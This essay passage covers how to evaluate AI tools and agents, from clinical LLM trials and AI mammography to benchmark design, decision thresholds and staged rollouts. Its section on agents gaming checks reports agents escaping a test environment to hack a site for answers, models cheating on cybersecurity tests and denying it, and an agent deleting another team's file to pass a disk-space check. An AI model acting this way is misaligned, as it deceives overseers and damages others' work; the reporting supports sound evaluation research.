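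*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, that tested how much the choice of judge matters. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which one the model had influenced. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

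After receiving the feedback, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

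For 59 of the patients, academic physicians who had not met the patient read the notes. They found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans than for the originals. The clinic physicians, who had met the patients, found a difference of only 4 points. Even that figure may be too favourable to the revised plans. The researchers had picked many of these patients because the clinic physician had rated the original plan as very harmful, and some of those ratings were probably too harsh by chance, which would make the revisions look better in comparison.

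The academic physicians could still be right. Much of the disagreement seemed to be about patients with uncontrolled hypertension. The academics expected the extra care the model recommended to help these patients more than the clinic physicians did. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The clinic physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted they would keep taking the medicine.

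The laboratory results, which don't depend on either group's opinion, showed no significant change in how often patients would have received the right treatment for malaria, anaemia or urinary infection. After the feedback, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more tests for urinary infection, and one of each was positive. They ordered fewer malaria tests that would have been negative, which reduced some waste. In one case, the model advised a health worker to confirm malaria with a test before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and left the malaria drug in the plan.

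Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to classify the advice. The advising model recommended almost four changes per patient. About 53% of them would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers made about a third of the changes, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random. A system that acted on its own would have made all the changes, good and bad. The physician's plan is a reasonable standard for a health worker with less training, though it is not always right.

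The study could not measure patients' outcomes, because for ethical reasons nobody carried out the health workers' plans.

### When the patient asks the chatbot

People who consult a chatbot at home have to describe their own symptoms and judge the reply without a clinician. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asking what might be wrong and what to do, with choices from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

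Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right action 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action less than 45% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

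In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, well below 95%, partly because people left out important symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. People also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were relevant, and the conditions people listed at the end were relevant only slightly more often.

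The models also made errors of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models' exam scores were a poor predictor of how well people did when using them. On some topics, a model answered more than 80% of medical exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered the matching scenario correctly. However, the participants were not ill, and someone in pain might describe it better or worse than someone reading about it. The models are also old now, and one that asked better questions could get some of the missing information from users. A developer would have to test that on real people, because simulated patients did better than the participants, and their results only weakly matched the participants' results.

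### When accuracy is enough

Lord, Irwig and Simes (2006) argued that evidence of accuracy can be enough, without a trial of patients' outcomes, when a new test finds the same patients as the old one. If the new test is just as sensitive but safer, cheaper or less prone to false alarms, earlier trials already show how well treatment works for the patients it finds. A more sensitive test also finds additional patients, whose disease may be milder or respond differently to treatment. Accuracy is then enough only if there is good reason to think that treatment helps these additional patients as much as it helps the others.

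AI Consult doesn't meet this condition. It comments on almost any illness a clinic sees, so no group of earlier trials covers all the treatments it might suggest. The argument also holds only if doctors act on the new test as they did on the old one, but the Penda officers often did not act on the alerts.

Breast cancer screening is a better candidate, because the treatments are well established and radiologists already act on the scans. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10 and one read the rest, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan.

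The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal scan and before the next one is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that these cancers tend to be more aggressive, so their rate is an important measure of how well screening works. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the results for 105,934 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result just met that standard, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

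The accuracy results look more impressive, with sensitivity rising from 73.8% to 80.5% and specificity unchanged at 98.5%. But these figures imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 versus 262), while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). Even if the number of interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would have risen to 78.4%, because each additional cancer found at screening raises it.

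Finding the other 65 or so cancers early could help if they would otherwise have shown up at a later screening, but some might never have caused symptoms, and treating those would have done only harm. According to Lund University, most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is consistent with useful early detection but doesn't prove it. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round of screening would suggest that the system found them early. An accuracy study that counts every cancer equally can't distinguish cancers found usefully early from those that would never have caused symptoms. *Target practice* (Lord, Staub and colleagues, 2011) discusses how to choose which conditions such a study should count.

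There is still a good case for using the system. It reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, which is valuable because breast radiologists are scarce, and the trial makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely. Interval cancers are a surrogate, an earlier result that stands in for the outcome people care about most, deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years to study. The surrogate is reasonable here because an interval cancer already harms the patient, whereas a low rating for a doctor's note may not.

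### Designing a trial of an AI tool

Researchers can randomise patients, clinicians or whole clinics. Randomising patients gives the most information per person, but a clinician who learns from the tool will also use what she has learned on patients in the control group. Clinicians at Penda did learn from their tool, AI Consult, in 2025. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which its first response to any part of the notes was a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, so they had learned to avoid some mistakes before being warned.

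Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers to limit this problem. The drawback is that patients who see the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. The *design effect* is the factor by which the number of patients has to increase to make up for this:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of patients per officer, and $\rho$ measures how similar the outcomes of one officer's patients are, from 0 (no more alike than other patients' outcomes) to 1 (identical). Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.006. Even this slight similarity makes 9,000 patients only as informative as 6,000 independent ones. If the researchers had randomised the 16 clinics instead, each clinic would have had about 580 patients. With the same $\rho$,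 the design effect would have been about 4.3, and the 9,347 patients in the main analysis would have been only as informative as about 2,200 independent ones.

Randomising officers doesn't prevent *spillover*, in which the tool also changes care in the control group. Officers in both groups worked at the same clinics and could talk to one another. In the 2025 survey, one clinician mentioned a "ripple effect on non users of AI". Some officers in the later trial's control group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study. If the control group gets a third of the tool's benefit, the measured difference shrinks by a third, and the trial needs more than twice as many patients to detect it.

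Abaluck and colleagues compared two plans for the same patient, so differences between patients couldn't affect the comparison. This is a very efficient way to detect changes in a clinician's decisions. But a patient can receive only one of the plans, so the method can't compare the plans' effects on health.

Harm is rare in primary care, so most trials will need a surrogate outcome, and a poor one can worsen when care improves. In the 2025 Penda study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have wanted medicine whether or not they needed it. A tool that stopped needless prescriptions could therefore lead more patients to seek care elsewhere, even while improving their care.

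Having a language model rate the notes is inexpensive but carries a similar risk. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while the physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1's figure may be larger because the clinicians had already revised their notes in response to another language model's feedback. More reliable surrogates are closer to the outcome, such as whether a patient with newly diagnosed hypertension starts treatment and whether her blood pressure is lower six months later.

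An AI product can also change before the trial is over. Agweyu and colleagues used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and published their results about a year later, when newer models were available. They describe the findings as a benchmark for that period. Keeping one version throughout the trial makes the result easier to interpret, but it may apply to a product that nobody still uses. Letting the developer update the tool tests something closer to what a clinic would buy, but an average over several versions can hide a harmful update. If researchers record which version each patient's clinician used and give updates to randomly chosen clinicians first, they can compare versions within the trial.

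Penda's software also has a *shadow mode*, in which the tool analyses a visit and stores its alerts without showing them. A clinic could run a new version this way and have physicians review the alerts that differ from the old version's. If there are few differences and none would change treatment, the earlier trial probably still applies. If the new version would change many patients' treatment, the clinic needs another trial to find out whether they would be better off.

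## What should an evaluation of an agent measure instead?

A randomised trial can estimate how much better or worse the results are with an agent than without it. Few developers can afford a trial for every version of an agent, but they can design cheaper tests that estimate the same difference.

### The agent's value against an alternative

The quantity to estimate is the difference between two policy values. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_0$ is the alternative and $Y_t$ is the benefit at step $t$, minus harm and cost, the difference is

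$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y_1+\dots+Y_T]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Y_1+\dots+Y_T]$$

An evaluator has to specify the alternative used for comparison, the population of tasks or patients, and the horizon over which to count consequences.

Suppose a company has 1,000 software maintenance tasks, and each success adds 1 point of value. Agent A works on live data, so its failures are irreversible and each subtracts 50 points. Agent B works on a copy, so each of its failures subtracts 2.

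| Who does the tasks | Successes | Failures | Cost of each failure | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 970 | 30 | 50 | −530 |
| Agent B | 940 | 60 | 2 | +820 |
| Engineers | 920 | 80 | 2 | +760 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Agent A has the highest success rate, but using it is worse for the company than leaving the tasks undone. If each of A's failures costs $c$, A's total is $970-30c$, which exceeds B's 820 only when $c$ is below 5.

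B's lead over the engineers depends on how long the evaluator tracks outcomes. If 20 of B's apparent successes contain faults that appear a month later, B actually has 920 successes and 80 failures, and its total falls to 760, the same as the engineers'. An evaluator who stopped counting after a week would miss these faults. The choice of tasks also affects the result, because A's failures would seem to do little harm if every task in the test had backups.

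Severe failures also make the total harder to estimate. With 1,000 tasks, the 95% interval for B's total runs from about 776 to 864, while A's runs from about −1,070 to +10 because A's total depends on a few severe failures.

### When to act, ask or decline

Many agents can ask a person for help or decline a task, and the threshold probability from decision-curve analysis extends to these options. Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure costs $L$, and the agent's chance of success on a particular task is $p$. Acting is then worth $p-(1-p)L$ on average, and declining is worth 0. If $v$ is the average value of handing the task to a person, after paying for her time, the agent should act rather than ask when

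$$p>\frac{v+L}{1+L}$$

If nobody is available, or if asking would do more harm than good, the agent's other option is to decline, and $v$ in the formula becomes 0.

An engineer's work is worth 0.76 per task in the example. Agent A should therefore act only if its chance of success is above 99.5%, or above 98% if no engineer is available. The corresponding thresholds for B are 92% and 67%. A succeeds on 97% of tasks, which is below both of its thresholds, so if it can't tell which tasks it is likely to get wrong, it shouldn't act on any of them.

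But suppose A is confident about 900 tasks, and would fail one of them, and is doubtful about the other 100, and would fail 29 of those. If it acts on the 900, it earns 899 − 50 = 849. Handing the other 100 to engineers adds 76, assuming the engineers do as well on these as on the rest. The total is 925, more than B's 820. Yet A would complete only 89.9% of the tasks by itself instead of 97%, so a benchmark that counts every request for help as a failure would give the version that never asks a higher score.

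*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' confidence ratings predict their success. It covered 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer service tasks and on GAIA, a set of general research and file-handling tasks. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. Newer models' ratings were closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA they were no better than older models' ratings at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest models they were worse.

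An agent needs that ability before it acts, so that it can decide when to ask. These agents gave their ratings only after they had finished, which would be too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

### Final states and repeated runs

A program can often check what an agent achieved without judging each step. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model simulates a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent talks to the customer and uses the company's software. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the correct final state, regardless of the steps the agent took.

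Yao and colleagues also measured reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all $k$ separate attempts. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their attempts. One always completes the same half of the tasks, so its pass^4 is 50%. The other has an even chance on every task, so its pass^4 is about 6%. A company could give the first agent the tasks it can do, but it couldn't rely on the second for any task. In their 2024 tests, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%.

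*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder with a fictional bank whose products and rules fill 698 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it. The best agent completed 25.5% of tasks in one attempt, and no agent had a pass^4 above 13.4%. With a 25.5% success rate, pass^4 would have been 0.4% if all the tasks had been equally hard, so the agents were much more dependable on some tasks than on others. Newer models score higher. In separate runs for Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max has the top score, 51.3%.

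A single run can be misleading, even for a task that looks easy. In an experiment described in *Divergent Paths* (2026), three models each attempted 200 preselected customer service tasks 50 times. Depending on the model, 94 to 123 of the tasks sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Having to guide a customer can also make a task harder. *DuplexWorld* (2026) reports that in τ²-bench, an extension of τ-bench, success rates fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when agents had to guide a user through the steps instead of working alone.

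A correct final database doesn't prove that the agent followed the rules. If the agent cancels the right booking without checking the caller's identity, the database looks the same as if it had checked. Rabanser and colleagues therefore had a language model search the full transcripts for violations such as skipped identity checks and unauthorised changes. The most common violation it found was charging or refunding the wrong amount. However, the language model doing the search also makes mistakes.

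### Harm from acting and from failing to act

Final-state checks usually count all failures equally. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) weights errors in medical advice by how much harm they could cause. Its 100 cases are based on real questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, and each case lists an average of 42 possible actions. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. In the main score, mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

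The main analysis covered 20 language models and four specialised medical tools. Their advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. The researchers also scored doing nothing, which could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases but would have been rated as perfect by a score that counted only harmful recommendations.

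The automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the advice implied it without stating it. The systems' error rates may therefore be too high for doctors who would fill in the obvious steps. The figure for doing nothing isn't inflated in this way, so the systems' advantage over it may be larger than it appears.

The weights are harder to defend as a measure of value. The researchers chose 1, 8 and 24 because they gave stable rankings, and nobody asked patients whether a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The ratings also exclude financial costs. So the score is useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't measure how much good a system would do in a clinic.

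*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance in six models. On its harm scale, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful advice. Claude Opus assigned these scores and was also one of the models tested, but it too did worse on omissions than on harmful advice.

A severity scale can still hide large differences in losses if its range is too narrow. Rabanser and colleagues give violations a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, multiply the average severity by the violation rate, and subtract the result from 1. If every failure in the maintenance example were a violation, with A's failures rated high and B's rated medium, both agents would score 0.97, even though A's failures cost the company 1,500 and B's cost 120. The researchers rightly keep this score out of their overall average, so that consistency can't compensate for rare disasters. A company would still need to estimate the actual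 losses.

### Actions in medical records

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 300 tasks in a simulated medical records system with 100 patient profiles. In one type of task, the agent looks up a patient's potassium level and orders a supplement if the level is low. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.7% of the tasks. It answered 85% of the questions about the records correctly but completed only 54% of the tasks that required changing them.

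Agents have improved quickly on this kind of task. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 succeeded on 91% of tasks in a later version of the work, and on 98% with a memory. But the original benchmark was easier than real work. It allowed at most eight rounds of interaction. When an agent ordered a drug, the software checked the order's content and reported success without adding the order to the record, so an early mistake couldn't affect anything the agent read later.

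*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) carried out the agents' orders. Each of its 100 tasks runs on a separate copy of a patient's record and takes 27 tool calls on average. Afterwards, programs check whether the record contains, for example, a prescription for the right drug at the right dose, and a language model grades written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate, 46%, but completed only 28% of tasks in all three attempts. If errors were independent and any error made the task fail, a 46% success rate over 27 calls would require about 97% accuracy per call.

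However, as in the tests of MIRA, the simulated patient never takes the drug. *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a longer path through a hospital, from triage to treatment, and scores results, process and professional ethics separately. One of its process scores measures how far the agent's tests overlap with those in the original case. An agent that reached the same diagnosis with fewer tests would lose points on that score, even though the patient might prefer fewer tests.

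### Side effects and running costs

An agent can complete its task and still damage something else. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes AppWorld, a set of 750 tasks in nine apps, with tests that check for unintended changes as well as completion. Evaluators can do the same elsewhere by comparing copies of the whole system from before and after a run and examining every change the task didn't require. The comparison won't reveal harm outside the system, such as an email that gave one customer's details to another, so evaluators also need a log of everything the agent sent.

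An evaluation should also count the resources an agent uses, including time. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, searching the bank's documents with typed commands, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 but took roughly nine times as long. A check of the final state would not record this difference, even though a customer waiting for a replacement card would notice it.

In the maintenance example, B's advantage over the engineers is only 60 per 1,000 tasks, or 0.06 per task. That advantage disappears if B's computing and the time people spend checking its work together cost 0.06 more per task than the engineers' own time.

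### Agents that game the check

An agent can satisfy a check without doing the work, which AI researchers call reward hacking. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The same month, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most denied it when asked.

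The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, which a check of free disk space would have counted as a success.

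The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large could reverse a comparison based on outcome checks alone. If one agent passes 90 of 100 checks but cheats in 30 of those runs, it has only 60 honest passes, fewer than an agent that passes 70 without cheating. Gray Swan's average is also limited because it counts a harmless shortcut the same as a destructive one.

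Evaluators should inspect how the agent reached the result. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, encourages evaluators to search transcripts for cheating and share what they find. Its own team used software to search old test runs and had people confirm each case of successful cheating, although NIST warns that the software may have missed some cases. Evaluators can then count a run as a failure if the agent cheated, and penalize any damage it caused.

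Going back to answer keys wouldn't solve the problem, because answers can leak too. In December 2025, the maintainers of the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results after discovering that the agent's worked examples included test cases.

### Disputed costs, imperfect simulators and slow outcomes

People will disagree about how bad a failure is, and asking language models to decide doesn't settle it. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which agreement between different models' absolute scores was 0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The physicians in the NOHARM study agreed much better, at 0.78 on a similar scale, when they judged which actions a plan contained. But that is easier to agree on than how many needless tests are worth one prevented stroke.

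The decision often doesn't require an exact figure. One manager might put the cost of A's failures at 20 and another at 100, but both should choose B because both figures are above 5, the point at which the choice changes. An evaluator can report that threshold, as a decision curve does, so that people need to argue only if their estimates fall on different sides of it.

Simulations can also mislead, because simulated users may be easier to help than real ones and the tasks may contain mistakes. Bean and colleagues found that chatbots got better results with simulated patients than with real people. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since released a corrected version. An agent may therefore fail because the task is faulty, or succeed because the simulated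 customer is unusually helpful. Reading a sample of transcripts from both failures and successes can reveal these faults, and comparing simulated conversations with real ones shows where the simulator is too easy.

The hardest problem to avoid is that real outcomes are slow and expensive to observe, which limited the Penda trial. But many of an agent's failures, such as a broken program or a wrong refund, appear within days, and evaluators can count those directly. For slower outcomes, they need a surrogate measure. The expense of measuring outcomes is a good reason to run cheaper tests first, but it doesn't make matching an answer key better evidence of benefit.

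### What component tests are good for

Accuracy tests of single components are still useful for finding out why an agent fails. PhysicianBench divides its tasks into 670 checkpoints, covering steps such as finding a laboratory result, interpreting it and ordering a drug. Liu and colleagues found that failures were spread across retrieval, reasoning and action, so improving only one of these would not be enough. Component tests are also fast, so they are useful for checking that an update hasn't broken something that used to work.

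A component's score doesn't show how much the whole agent would gain if that component improved. A better method is to replace the component with a perfect one and rerun the whole task. When Shi and colleagues gave agents the bank documents they needed, the best success rate rose from 25.5% to only 39.7%, so agents would still fail most of the tasks even with perfect retrieval.

Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, applied this method to a small model that decides whether an airline agent's next action should go ahead, needs checking or should be refused. A search program looked up the relevant rule for the model. The model's decisions scored 0.58 with the program's results, close to the 0.60 they scored with the correct rule every time and well above the 0.32 they scored with a random rule. The program would look useless if judged only by how often its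 top result was the correct rule, which was 7% of the time, but its results often suited the customer's situation even when they weren't the correct rule.

The test had only 85 decisions from 15 tasks, and the 95% interval for the difference between 0.58 and 0.60 runs from 0.23 worse to 0.21 better. The test shows that the 7% figure was a poor guide to the search program's usefulness, but it doesn't prove that the program is good enough. The score for decisions is also a per-case accuracy metric, so it doesn't account for how serious each error is.

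### From component tests to a randomised rollout

Each kind of evidence can expose some bad agents before they cause harm, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest and safest.

| Stage | What evaluators do | What a good result can rule out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Compare single steps with known answers | The lack of a basic skill the agent needs | Whether the steps work together |
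| Simulation | Run whole tasks many times on a copy of the system | Frequent failures and damage under the simulated conditions | What happens where the simulator is wrong |
| Logged data | Estimate the policy's value from past decisions | Large losses, if overlap is good and the records include the confounders | The effects of actions that people rarely took |
| Silent running | Record what the agent would do in live cases, without letting it act | Frequent forbidden or plainly unsafe proposals in current cases | What would follow from its actions |
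| Randomised rollout | Let the agent act on randomly chosen tasks, or in randomly chosen teams or clinics | An average loss larger than the margin of error | Very rare disasters, later effects and future versions |

*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) argues that evaluations should cover whole tasks, the agent's decisions about when to involve a person, and its performance when conditions change. Simulation is the safest place to test all three. Evaluators can include tasks the agent should refuse, make a tool fail partway through a task, or give the same instruction in different words. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled technical faults well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request.

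A simulation needs many tasks to rule out rare disasters. If an agent completes $n$ independent tasks without a disaster, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below about $3/n$. At that confidence, 300 tasks without a disaster rule out a rate above 1%, and ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such tasks. These bounds apply only to tasks like those in the simulation.

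Logged data come from real cases, but hidden confounding or too few matching cases can make the estimates worthless. An organisation with too few matching cases should skip this stage rather than treat a weak estimate as a pass.

Silent running, like Penda's shadow mode, tests the agent on current cases, including kinds that nobody thought to simulate. However, a person still makes each decision, so silent running can't show how the agent responds to the results of its own mistakes.

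Only a randomised rollout measures the difference in value directly. In the maintenance example, the company would need about 2,550 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting B's advantage over the engineers. About 360 per group would be enough to detect that A is worse, but A would cause about 11 irreversible failures during the trial. A simulation with 300 tasks would probably have produced about nine such failures on a copy of the data, where they would have done almost no harm.

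Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it leaves a restricted pilot, with stricter requirements for agents that work without human approval. The rollout can begin with actions that people can easily undo. If B does well on those, the company can let it handle a small random share of the riskier tasks, with an engineer ready to stop it and a preset limit on losses.
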